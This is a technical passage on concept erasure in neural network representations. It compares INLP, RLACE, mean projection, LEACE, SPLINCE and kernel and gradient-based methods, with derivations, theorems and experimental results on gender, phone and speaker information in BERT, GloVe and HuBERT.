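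This procedure is not guaranteed to reach the solution, and in practice the loss did not settle smoothly. So Ravfogel and colleagues stopped at intervals, held the matrix fixed and trained the probe to convergence. They kept the matrix that left the probe with the highest loss. This check matters for adversarial methods in general. When they fine-tuned BERT itself to defeat a gender classifier, that classifier's accuracy fell below 55%, but a newly trained one recovered gender with over 99% accuracy.

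### What RLACE gained

On GloVe, deleting one dimension with RLACE reduced the accuracy of linear gender prediction to almost 50%, whereas INLP had not reached that level after deleting 20. The results for BERT biographies, with the activations reduced to 300 dimensions, show the benefit of deleting fewer dimensions. Always guessing the more common gender in these biographies is 53.5% accurate.

| Edit | Dimensions deleted | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap between genders |
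| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| RLACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

RLACE stopped linear gender prediction by deleting one dimension, which lowered profession accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for INLP. INLP, which deleted 100 dimensions, narrowed the gap between the genders slightly more. When RLACE also deleted 100 dimensions, it came close to the same gap, and its profession accuracy was still 5 points higher than INLP's.

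The advantage largely disappeared when the researchers first fine-tuned BERT to predict professions. Both methods then left profession accuracy at about 85%, and neither changed the gap between the genders by more than about one standard deviation across runs. Preventing linear probes from detecting gender therefore did little to improve fairness in that model.

These results also change how we should interpret the number of INLP rounds. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions" in the word vectors. RLACE brought linear probes to the same accuracy by deleting one direction. Equalising the class means of a two-valued concept never requires removing more than one dimension, so the number of rounds measures how many different probes can predict the concept, not how many dimensions must be removed to prevent linear prediction.

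RLACE does not resolve the conflict between removing a concept and preserving performance on a correlated task. In the six-person example, the projection RLACE chooses removes the direction of the mean difference between women and men, which is proportional to (3, 11). Afterward, no linear probe for gender has a lower loss than a constant guess, and one dimension remains, whereas INLP left none. A retrained profession classifier can get five of the six people right. But the original classifier labels the nurse at (1, 5) a surgeon, because the projection changes her profession coordinate to −0.34. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every removal method based on probes has failures of this kind.

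Later work has simplified the search for the direction. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) describes *mean projection*, a method proposed in 2022 that computes the difference between the class means and projects out that direction without training a probe. Its proponents argued that it is more effective than INLP and changes the vectors less. LEACE also equalises the class means, but with the smallest possible change to the activations.

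## The exact condition for removing every linear readout

Linear probes cannot achieve lower loss than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average activation. We can therefore test whether any linear probe could succeed by comparing the class averages, without training probes one after another. Mean projection and LEACE both rely on this result. *LEACE* proved it for any number of classes and derived the smallest affine edit that makes the averages equal.

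### Defining linear guardedness

A linear predictor gives each of K classes a score, η(x) = Wx + b. A loss function ℓ(η, z) measures how badly the scores η fit the true class z. The loss is convex if its value at the average of several score vectors is never greater than the average of their losses. Logistic regression, support vector machines and least squares use convex losses.

The activations X *linearly guard* the label Z if, for every nonnegative convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. For example, with two equally common classes and the logistic loss, the best constant prediction is 50%, which gives an expected loss of one bit per example. If X linearly guards Z, no linear predictor with weights W and bias b has an expected loss below one bit.

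The formal definition in *LEACE* requires X to be among the worst of all random vectors for predicting Z. This is equivalent to requiring that no linear predictor using X beat the best constant prediction, because a vector that is always zero permits only constant predictions, and no vector can be worse than that.

### The equal-means theorem

The theorem states that the following conditions are equivalent:

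- X linearly guards Z.
- Every class has the same average activation.
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every class indicator (a variable that is 1 for members of the class and 0 for everyone else).
- Every linear score has the same average in every class.

Equal averages imply guardedness by Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Let μ_z be the average activation of class z. For any linear predictor,

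E[ℓ(WX + b, z) | Z = z] ≥ ℓ(Wμ_z + b, z).

If every μ_z equals the overall average μ, the right-hand side is the loss of the constant prediction Wμ + b. The predictor's loss, averaged over the classes, is therefore no lower than the loss of this constant prediction.

For the converse, we only need one convex loss for which unequal averages help. Take logistic regression with two classes, labelled Z = 0 and Z = 1, and let p be the frequency of class 1. The best constant predicts the probability p. Starting from that constant, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weights is

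E[(p − Z)X] = −Cov(X, Z) = −p(1 − p)δ.

If the mean difference δ is not zero, a small step from zero weights in the direction of δ reduces the loss, so the constant predictor is not optimal. The same formula shows that zero covariance and equal class means are equivalent. With K classes, the derivative for class k is −p_k(μ_k − μ), and the same argument applies.

The converse can fail for other losses. Suppose 90% of examples belong to class 1, which has a probability of 95% when x = 1 and 85% when x = −1. The average x differs between the classes, but class 1 is more likely at both values, so always giving class 1 a score of 1 minimizes the hinge loss. Finding that a support vector machine does no better than a constant therefore doesn't establish guardedness, but finding that the best logistic regression weights are exactly zero does.

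### Which edits satisfy the condition

An affine edit has the form r(x) = Px + c, where P is a matrix and c a constant vector. Covariance is linear, so

Cov(PX + c, Z) = P Cov(X, Z).

The edited activations linearly guard Z exactly when P maps every difference between class means to zero. With two classes, this condition is Pδ = 0.

This condition determines which direction the edit must delete, but not which subspace it must project onto. For any probe w with w·δ ≠ 0, the matrix I − δwᵀ/(wᵀδ) projects onto the null space of w and deletes δ. So projecting along δ onto the null space of even a very inaccurate probe removes every linear readout, as long as that probe's average scores differ between the classes. The orthogonal projection moves activations along w instead, which is why refitted probes can regain accuracy.

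K class means have at most K − 1 independent differences, so an edit never has to delete more than K − 1 dimensions. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, the edit in *LEACE* deletes 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 and still left probes more accurate than always guessing the most common tag.

### Mean projection

The most direct way to satisfy Pδ = 0 is to compute δ and project it out orthogonally, with P = I − δδᵀ/(δᵀδ). *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed this as mean projection. They point out that a support vector machine's weights depend mainly on the points near the boundary between the classes. Two datasets can share those points, and hence the weights, even if their other points are distributed very differently, whereas the mean depends on every point.

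They repeated Ravfogel and colleagues' gender experiments on GloVe word vectors and compared the two methods.

| Measure | Mean projection | INLP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear accuracy, male or female | 50.6% after 1 projection | 50.5% after 14 rounds |
| Linear accuracy, male, female or neutral | 34% after 2 projections | 35% after 12 rounds |
| Nonlinear accuracy, male or female | 81.6% | 85.0% after 35 rounds |
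| Nearest neighbours changed, random words | 8 of 120 | 43 of 120 |
| Nearest neighbours changed, first names | 24 of 66 | 56 of 66 |

The study by Haghighatkhah and colleagues also suggests that INLP improved agreement with human judgements of word similarity mostly by deleting dimensions of any kind, rather than by removing gender. Mean projection raised the correlation on SimLex-999 only from 0.373 to 0.385, while INLP raised it to 0.489. Following mean projection with 34 projections along random directions raised the correlation to 0.478 on average. Random projections alone raised it to 0.447.

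### Deriving the smallest edit

Mean projection usually moves activations further than necessary. LEACE minimises the mean squared change, E‖r(X) − X‖², among all affine edits with Pδ = 0. To derive LEACE for two classes, first assume that the activations have mean zero, and let Σ be their covariance matrix over both classes together.

We can treat each output coordinate separately. Row i of P, written pᵢ, produces coordinate i of the edited activation, so we want pᵢ·X to be close to Xᵢ = eᵢ·X. The mean squared error is (pᵢ − eᵢ)ᵀΣ(pᵢ − eᵢ), and the condition Pδ = 0 requires pᵢ·δ = 0. At the constrained minimum, Σ(pᵢ − eᵢ) must be a multiple of δ, so pᵢ − eᵢ is a multiple of w = Σ⁻¹δ. The condition pᵢ·δ = 0 then determines which multiple:

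pᵢ = eᵢ − (δᵢ / w·δ)w.

Stacking the rows gives

P = I − δwᵀ/(wᵀδ).

If the activations have a nonzero average μ, we add the centring constant from earlier, and the complete edit is

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / w·δ] δ.

The fraction is the activation's score on the probe w minus the average score, divided by the gap between the two classes' average scores. An activation that scores half that gap above average moves by −δ/2.

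In the earlier Gaussian example, Σ was the covariance within each class. The covariance over both classes is Σ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ. Using it in place of Σ changes the length of Σ⁻¹δ but not its direction. The length cancels in P, so either matrix gives the same edit.

The result doesn't depend on how we measure distance. The same calculation works if we replace coordinate i with any linear readout a·x. It shows that the closest readout with equal class averages is a − (a·δ / w·δ)w, which is exactly the readout we get by applying a after the edit. LEACE therefore changes every linear readout as little as the condition allows, so it minimises the mean squared change under every inner product.

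If we know the label of each activation we edit, we can make an even smaller change by subtracting the average of its class and adding the overall average. *LEACE* calls this the oracle version. We usually don't have labels for new text, but the ordinary edit doesn't need them.

### Whitening and the probe's null space

*LEACE* describes the same edit in three steps, which also work for more than two classes:

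1. Whiten the activations by multiplying them by Σ^(−1/2).
2. Delete the differences between the whitened class means by orthogonal projection.
3. Multiply by Σ^(1/2) to undo the whitening.

For two classes, the whitened mean difference is Σ^(−1/2)δ. Carrying out the three steps gives

Σ^(1/2) [I − Σ^(−1/2)δδᵀΣ^(−1/2) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] Σ^(−1/2) = I − δδᵀΣ⁻¹/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

which is the matrix P above. Whitening helps because correlated noise is what tilts a least-squares probe away from δ. In whitened coordinates the probe's weights are parallel to the mean difference, so an orthogonal projection onto the probe's null space deletes exactly the right direction.

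In the original coordinates, w = Σ⁻¹δ is the least-squares probe, up to scale. So LEACE projects activations onto this probe's null space (shifted to pass through μ), but it moves them along δ.

This is also an orthogonal projection under the inner product xᵀΣ⁻¹y, because the vector that represents w is then Σw = δ, which makes δ perpendicular to the probe's null space. The usual argument for erasure is therefore correct for a least-squares probe if we measure perpendicularity with this inner product, but it is generally wrong if we use the dot product.

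In the Gaussian example, LEACE sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.8x₂, x₂), and mean projection sends it to (0, x₂). Both reduce the accuracy of refitted probes to 50%, but the mean squared change is 1.36 for LEACE and 2 for mean projection. The oracle version of LEACE would need a change of 1. The orthogonal projection onto the probe's null space changes the activations by 0.83, but it leaves refitted probes at 68%.

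### Choosing where the activations land

Since the condition leaves the landing place free, we can also choose it to protect a particular task. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* calls its method SPLINCE, for "simultaneous projection for linear concept removal and covariance preservation". Let τ be the mean difference for the task, for example between nurses and surgeons. SPLINCE finds the smallest edit for which

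Pδ = 0 and Pτ = τ.

When both the concept and the task have two classes, the solution has the same form as LEACE,

P = I − δvᵀ/(vᵀδ),

but with a different probe, v = Σ⁻¹(δ − kτ), where we choose the number k so that v·τ = 0. The probe v predicts the concept as well as it can while giving both task classes the same average score. No such probe exists if δ and τ are parallel, because then deleting one deletes the other.

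For example, let the activations have variance 1 in each of two uncorrelated coordinates, with δ = (1, 1) and τ = (1, 0). The two edits are:

| Edit | (x₁, x₂) moves to | τ moves to | Mean squared change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEACE | ((x₁ − x₂)/2, (x₂ − x₁)/2) | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| SPLINCE | (x₁ − x₂, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |

For a frozen task classifier that reads the first coordinate, LEACE halves the gap between the classes, while SPLINCE leaves it unchanged. But both methods' outputs depend only on x₁ − x₂, so a classifier trained on either output has the same information.

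This holds for any two projections P and Q that delete the same directions. The difference between x and Px lies in the deleted directions, so Qx = QPx. Likewise, Px = PQx. Each edited activation is therefore a linear function of the other, and every linear score on one is also a linear score on the other. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* proves that a linear classifier refitted without a penalty on its weights, using a loss with a unique minimum, makes identical predictions on Px and Qx. Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE can thus lead to different predictions only when the next step is frozen, penalised or nonlinear. This matters most inside a language model, where retraining the later layers is rarely practical.

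### Gender in BERT biographies

*LEACE* tested its edit on BERT activations for the biographies dataset, with gender as the concept and profession as the task. After LEACE deleted a single dimension, new logistic regressions predicted gender no more accurately than a constant guess. RLACE came close to this result but took roughly 100 times as long.

The effect on fairness depended on whether the profession classifier was retrained after the edit.

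| Profession classifier | Accuracy | Gap between genders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original activations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE, not refitted | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Without refitting, the gap fell by more than half. The correlation between each profession's gap and its proportion of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points but brought back most of the gap.

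This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that each linear score has the same average for women and men over all the biographies. The gap is the difference between how often the classifier is correct for women and for men within each profession. Equal average scores over all the biographies do not imply equal averages within a profession or equal rates of correct decisions.

### Equal means do not limit accuracy

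In an earlier example, a threshold classified 75% of cases correctly although the class means were equal, but the accuracy can be much higher. Suppose a single coordinate equals −1 with probability 0.9 and +9 otherwise in class A, and +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 otherwise in class B. Both means are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, and the best logistic regression has zero weight. Yet a threshold at zero classifies 90% of cases correctly. Replacing 0.9 with 0.99 and 9 with 99 raises this to 99%, so equal means place no useful limit on accuracy.

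Convex losses and accuracy give different results here because accuracy counts all mistakes equally, while convex losses depend on their size. A probe that uses the coordinate does slightly better on nine examples out of ten and is very wrong on the tenth. Under a convex loss, the increase on the tenth example at least cancels the total decrease on the other nine.

The example also shows a weakness in a common test. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a logistic probe fitted to the optimum on the same data as the edit gives every example the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Yet in our example, ranking the examples by the coordinate gives an AUROC of 0.81. Separately testing for the most accurate threshold would detect this remaining signal, which the logistic probe misses.

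Haghighatkhah and colleagues, who define guarding by accuracy, recognised that a few outliers can pull the mean away from most of a class. They propose replacing each class mean with a Tukey median, a point chosen so that every half-space containing it also contains as many of the class's points as possible. Removing the direction between the two medians guarantees that every linear classifier makes at least a certain number of errors. In d dimensions, that number may be only one in d + 1 points of the smaller class, or one in 301 for GloVe vectors. They also prove that for some datasets no single projection can do much better. Exact Tukey medians take too long to compute in hundreds of dimensions, so they recommend mean projection in practice.

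### New data and new speakers

The theorem is about the true class means, but in practice we estimate them from a sample. The error can be large when activations have many dimensions. Suppose two well-separated classes are normally distributed with variance 1 in each of 768 uncorrelated coordinates, and we estimate each mean from 1,000 examples. The error in δ then has a length of about √(768 × 2/1,000), or 1.24, and deleting the estimated direction leaves a true mean difference of about that length. Given enough new data, a linear probe could reach an accuracy of Φ(0.62), or 73%. With 100,000 examples per class, that accuracy drops to 52%.

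Earlier tests often missed this problem because they fitted the edit and the new probes on the same data, where the edit makes the class means equal. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) fitted the edit, trained the probes and tested the probes on three separate sets of data. They applied LEACE to BERT and to HuBERT, a speech model. The speech concepts were the *phone* (the speech sound at each moment) and the speaker's identity.

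| Concept | Before LEACE | After LEACE | Most common class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender, BERT | 99.1% | 58.6% | 53.5% |
| Gender, BERT fine-tuned on professions | 96.1% | 68.5% | 53.5% |
| Phone, HuBERT | 87.8% | 29.6% | 7.8% |
| Speaker, HuBERT | 79.9% | 54.4% | 2.7% |

The edit removed most of the linear information about gender and phones, but linear probes still performed well above the baseline in every case except perhaps the first. For phones, sampling error may not be the only cause, because the recordings used to fit the edit came from different speakers than those used to test it, and the average activation for a phone may vary between groups of speakers.

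The result for speakers is the worst because the labels themselves were new. The edit equalised the average activations for 40 speakers, and the probes then had to distinguish 40 others. The theorem does not guarantee that the differences among the second group lie in the directions that separate the first. When Naowarat and colleagues fitted the edit on the same recordings as the probes, accuracy fell to the baseline.

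They also fitted the edit on 1,172 speakers. Deleting 40 dimensions left the new speakers 39.7% identifiable, and deleting 500 of the 768 dimensions reduced this to 6.9%. But deleting 500 dimensions also raised the error rate for recognising phones from about 12% to 17%, and deleting 700 raised it to 37%. For a concept with an open-ended set of values, such as identity, there may be no small set of directions whose deletion works for people outside the sample.

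### Subgroups

Equal averages over a whole dataset can conceal differences within each part of it. Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are surgeons, with the proportions reversed for the men. After an edit, one coordinate has these averages:

| | Nurses | Surgeons | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Men | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Men and women have the same overall average, but women average 3 less than men within each profession. A probe trained only on nurses or only on surgeons could use this difference. The coordinate still distinguishes nurses from surgeons, and most of the nurses are women, which alone would give women a higher overall average. The lower average for women within each profession cancels this effect.

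With two professions, some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose an edit makes the averages of women and men equal within each profession, at m₁ for nurses and m₂ for surgeons. If a proportion q of the women and q′ of the men are nurses, the overall averages of women and men differ by

(q − q′)(m₁ − m₂).

When q and q′ differ, this is zero only if m₁ = m₂, and then no linear probe can detect the profession either. So no edit can linearly guard gender both overall and within each profession while keeping the professions linearly readable.

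Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measured how much information survives within task classes. They used four datasets, each with a two-class task and a two-class concept:

- biographies of surgeons and nurses, with gender as the concept;
- Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with the background as the concept;
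- tweets, with the task of detecting whether the author had mentioned another user and dialect as the concept;
- online comments from the Jigsaw dataset, with toxicity as the task and references to gender or sexual orientation as the concept.

After each edit, they trained a separate linear probe for the concept on each task class and used the true task label to choose which probe to apply. The scores below are the average of the accuracies on the two concept classes, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

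| Dataset | Before editing | After LEACE | After SPLINCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgeons and nurses | 98.6 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Waterbirds | 85.7 | 72.4 | 72.1 |
| Tweets | 61.8 | 38.1 | 38.3 |
| Jigsaw | 51.9 | 33.4 | 33.3 |

A single probe trained on both task classes scored below 10 on every dataset after either edit. But LEACE left gender almost as readable as before in biographies already known to describe a nurse. SPLINCE made little difference, as expected when both methods delete the same direction and the probes are refitted.

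The edits also reduced task accuracy for some groups. Pont and Garth retrained a task classifier after LEACE and measured its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of task and concept. This accuracy fell from 56.5% to 13.7% on Waterbirds, where 95% of the training photographs had matching birds and backgrounds, and from 78.8% to 59.5% on the surgeons and nurses. When they first trained a small nonlinear network to separate the concept from the task and then applied LEACE, these accuracies rose to 74.5% and 81.6%. The extra step reduced the within-class score on Jigsaw from 33.4 to 10.2, but the score on the biographies stayed at about 95.

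A linear alternative is to compute a separate mean difference within each task class and delete them all. Haghighatkhah and colleagues did this for the full biographies dataset, with one projection for each of the 28 professions. A classifier on the edited BERT activations identified professions with 75.2% accuracy, and the gap between the genders was 0.083. INLP, using 300 rounds, gave 74.7% accuracy and a gap of 0.065. Deleting the within-profession differences doesn't make the overall averages for the two genders equal, so a probe can still predict someone's gender by detecting their profession.

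## Whether unreadable by linear probes means absent

Once an edit makes the class means equal, no linear probe has a lower loss than a constant guess. The classes can still differ in other ways, such as how widely their activations spread or how the coordinates vary together. To find out whether any information about the concept remains, we have to compare the whole distributions, usually by measuring mutual information.

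### Mutual information and what a projection deletes

The entropy of a label, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), measures uncertainty in bits. For two equally common classes it is one bit. H(Z | X) is the average uncertainty left once we know the activation X, and the mutual information is the reduction:

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X).

It is zero exactly when X and Z are independent.

Let P be a projection onto the null space of a probe w. We can reconstruct any activation x from Px and w·x, because x is Px plus a multiple of the deleted direction, and w·x determines the multiple. The pair (PX, w·X) therefore has the same information about Z as X does, and the chain rule for mutual information splits it into two parts:

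I(X; Z) = I(PX; Z) + I(w·X; Z | PX).

The projection deletes only the last term, which is the information that the probe's score would add for someone who already had the rest of the activation. This can be very different from the information in the score by itself, as three examples show (in bits):

| Activation and label | w | Whole activation | Score alone | After projection | Deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
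| (y, y), with label y = ±1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The Gaussian example with correlated noise | (5, −4) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| (a, b), with label ab | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, a and b are independent coin flips worth −1 or +1. The score a has no information about the product ab, so the probe is useless as a classifier. But a and b together determine the product, so deleting a removes the whole bit of information about it. In the first row, deleting a perfect probe's score removes no information about the concept, because the remaining activations already determine it.

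### Information that a family of predictors can use

The mutual information between an activation and a concept doesn't depend on how hard the concept is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are useless to someone who can't decrypt them. The paper therefore defines information relative to a family V of predictors.

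Each predictor in V takes an activation and assigns a probability to every label. V must also include predictors that ignore the activation. The log loss of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the true label. Let H_V(Z) be the lowest average log loss that predictors in V can achieve without the activation, and H_V(Z | X) the lowest they can achieve with it. Then

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X).

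If V contains every function, the best predictor gives the true probabilities, and I_V equals the mutual information I(X; Z). A smaller family can't predict better, so I_V never exceeds I(X; Z). If V contains only logistic regressions, I_V = 0 means that X linearly guards Z for the log loss. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that an activation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear way can have high mutual information with the label but little usable information about it.

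Further processing can raise I_V, although the data processing inequality rules this out for mutual information. Suppose a layer replaces x with f(x), and a predictor q takes f(x) as input. Then q(f(x)) also predicts the label from x. If V contains every function, it already contains this one, so computing f gains nothing. If V contains only linear predictors and f is nonlinear, q(f(x)) may not be in V, and then the layer makes new predictions possible. In the coin-flip example, I_V is zero for linear predictors that take (a, b) as input, but one bit after a layer computes ab.

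Decrypting a text raises its usable information in the same way, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out. *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* connects this to deep networks, whose successive layers extract increasingly informative features. This would explain why Alain and Bengio's probes improved with depth even though the mutual information could not increase.

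If a trained classifier's log loss on new data is below H(Z), the difference is a lower bound on the mutual information. If the loss is not below H(Z), we can't infer an upper bound, so the mutual information could still be high.

### Three kinds of data with equal means

After an edit equalises the class means, how much information about the concept remains depends on how else the classes differ. In an exclusive-or pattern of four equal clusters, one class is around (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other is around (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both class means are at the origin, so LEACE leaves every activation unchanged. A linear classifier can reach at most 75% accuracy, by separating one cluster from the other three. But a small network can compute |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|, which is positive for the first class and negative for the second.

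A projection can remove the concept from these clusters, but only if it deletes a suitable direction. Deleting the first axis works because it leaves only x₂, which is independent of the class. If we delete the direction (1, 1) instead, one class ends up near zero and the other near (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so a nonlinear classifier can still identify the class. We can't use linear probes to choose between these projections, because the classes have equal means before and after either one.

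Suppose the classes have the same mean but different spreads. Each activation has ten independent, normally distributed coordinates with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 in the first class and 3 in the second. The best linear threshold classifies 62% of cases correctly. But the squared length of an activation averages 10 in the first class and 90 in the second, and a threshold near 25 on the squared length classifies 99% of cases correctly.

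No projection can remove the concept without deleting everything, because the spreads of the two classes differ along every direction. Even one remaining coordinate is enough to classify with 74% accuracy. Dividing each activation by its length removes the concept completely, because all directions are equally likely in both classes. That edit is nonlinear, and it keeps the direction of every activation.

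In the third case, equalising the means removes all information about the concept. Suppose the two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, so that one distribution is the other shifted by δ. Any projection with Pδ = 0 then gives the edited activations the same distribution in both classes, so the mutual information is zero. In the Gaussian example from the table, LEACE reduces it from 0.82 bits to zero, while projecting orthogonally onto the probe's null space leaves 0.14 bits. The same argument holds for non-normal distributions that differ only by a shift.

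If the classes are normally distributed with different covariances, an edit has to equalise the covariances as well as the means. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* describes a 2024 steering method that does this. For other distributions, the classes can still differ after their means and covariances match.

### Nonlinear classifiers after INLP

Word vectors encode gender partly in nonlinear ways. After INLP had reduced linear classifiers to chance accuracy on GloVe vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy using a network with one hidden layer. By Fano's inequality, if a classifier has error rate e on two equally common classes, the mutual information between the vectors and the classes is at least 1 − h(e) bits, where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. An error rate of 15% therefore means that at least 0.39 of the original one bit remains.

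They expected this, because they had designed INLP only to stop linear classifiers. More surprisingly, they reported in a footnote that another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, performed at chance. This classifier computes the similarity between a new word's vector x and each training word's vector y as exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), where γ is a positive number the researcher chooses, and predicts the class from a weighted sum of the similarities.

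However, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, repeated the test with the same training and test words and the same type of classifier, and got 94.4% accuracy. That implies at least 0.69 bits of information about gender. It's unclear why the results differ, but the choice of γ could explain it. If γ is too large for the typical distance between words, every word is similar only to itself, and the classifier can't generalise to new ones. Someone who had tried only the first kernel classifier could have concluded that gender was gone.

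### Passing guarded activations to another classifier

Often the practical worry is that another classifier's predictions will reveal gender, rather than that someone will probe for it directly. Suppose we edit activations so that linear probes can't detect gender, then train a linear classifier on them to predict professions. Early work on INLP assumed that this classifier's predictions could not depend on gender, because it is linear too. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) showed that whether that holds depends on how many professions the classifier can choose between.

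With two professions, the assumption holds under certain conditions. Suppose women and men are equally common and no linear classifier predicts gender with an accuracy above 50% + ε. Suppose also that a linear profession classifier answers "nurse" for a proportion a of the women and a smaller proportion b of the men. If we treat "nurse" as a guess that the person is a woman and the other answer as a guess that the person is a man, the guesses are correct in ½ + (a − b)/2 of cases. Because these guesses come from a linear classifier, their accuracy can't exceed 50% + ε, so a − b is at most 2ε. For example, if linear probes are at most 2 percentage points better than chance, the two rates differ by at most 4 points.

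Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove a similar theorem in terms of I_V, for classifiers whose output probabilities they round to one of two values. The proof uses the same idea. A second classifier that receives a yes-or-no answer can only keep, reverse or ignore it, so the combination is still a linear threshold.

Both results assume that linear thresholds fail to predict the concept, which LEACE does not guarantee. If gender had the distribution in the earlier example, where a threshold was 90% accurate despite equal class means, a classifier that used the same threshold to choose between two professions would reveal gender in 90% of cases.

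With more than two professions, the predictions can reveal gender even when a yes-or-no prediction could not. For the exclusive-or clusters, suppose a classifier has four outputs with weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The output with the highest score identifies the activation's quadrant. A second linear classifier that receives this prediction can always identify gender correctly by assigning the first and third quadrants to one gender and the second and fourth to the other.

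The four scores are linear in the activation, so they are no more useful to a linear probe than the activation itself. A linear probe can read the information after the classifier picks the highest score, or after a softmax with large weights approximates that choice. Ravfogel and colleagues generalise this to any data that a set of hyperplanes divides into regions that each contain one gender. A softmax classifier with one output per region can then reveal almost the whole bit of gender information. A language model also ends in a softmax over its vocabulary, so a final linear layer does not by itself guarantee that the output ignores the erased concept.

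To test this on real data, they used RLACE to remove gender from BERT activations of biographies. For 15 pairs of professions, ordinary two-class profession classifiers leaked little information about gender. They then trained a softmax classifier and a second classifier together, solely to recover gender. When the softmax had four to eight outputs, the two classifiers recovered gender perfectly.

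This result proves that the gender information was still there. However, each pair was effectively trained as a small nonlinear network for predicting gender, and the softmax classifier's intermediate labels served only that purpose rather than predicting professions. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary classifiers might leak less.

### Deleting a direction in a kernel's feature space

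One way to remove nonlinear information is to make it linear first. A kernel function κ(x, y) measures the similarity of two activations and equals the dot product of two feature vectors, Φ(x)·Φ(y). For two coordinates and κ(x, y) = (x·y)²,

Φ(x) = (x₁², √2x₁x₂, x₂²).

The middle feature separates the exclusive-or clusters, so a linear probe on Φ(x) works perfectly. We could then try to project that feature away. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) did this in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* by running the RLACE game on approximate feature vectors with 1,024 entries.

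The projected features must then be converted back into an activation, which is not always possible. At the point (1, 1), the features are (1, √2, 1), and projecting out the middle one gives (1, 0, 1). No activation has those features, because if x₁² and x₂² are both 1, x₁x₂ must be 1 or −1, not 0. The researchers therefore trained a network with two hidden layers to find activations whose features were as close as possible to the projected ones.

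They tested the method on GloVe, where every classifier was over 99% accurate at predicting gender before the edit. The table shows the accuracy of new classifiers after the edit.

| Kernel used for the edit | Same kernel and settings | Same kernel type, other settings | Network with one hidden layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 54% | not applicable | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
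| Gaussian | 69% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 94% | 97% |

The edits gave partial protection against probes using the same kernel and almost none against other nonlinear probes. Combining several kernels did not help. By Fano's inequality, 97% accuracy means that at least 0.81 bits of information about the concept remained after every edit.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that this fails because linear erasure in a feature space stops linear classifiers in that space, but nonlinear classifiers there can still succeed. Linear erasure would remove the concept completely if the features were roughly normally distributed, which resembles the case above where the classes differ only by a shift. Akbari and colleagues argue for reversing the steps, editing the activation first and then requiring that no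 later feature map makes the concept detectable.

### Following a nonlinear probe's gradient

Iskander and colleagues kept the iterative structure of INLP but replaced the linear probe with a small neural network. Let f(x) be the network's score, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. Near x, the score behaves like a linear function whose weights are the gradient ∇f(x), the vector of its rates of change along each coordinate. They therefore project using these local weights:

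x′ = x − [f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖²] ∇f(x).

If f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w everywhere, and the formula becomes the orthogonal projection onto the null space of w, as in INLP. For a nonlinear probe, the deleted direction varies between activations. After each step, the method trains a new network on the edited activations and repeats the projection.

The formula takes one gradient step on the loss ½f(x)², with a step size that would bring f(x) exactly to zero if f were linear. The method uses this loss because the gradient of the usual logistic loss nearly vanishes when the probe is confident, so the activations with the strongest gender signal would barely move.

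A perfect nonlinear probe may still detect the concept after one step. For the exclusive-or clusters, the probe f(x) = x₁x₂ has gradient (x₂, x₁). The formula moves (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5) and (1, −1) to (0.5, −0.5). The score shrinks from ±1 to ±0.25 but keeps its sign, so the same probe still classifies both points correctly.

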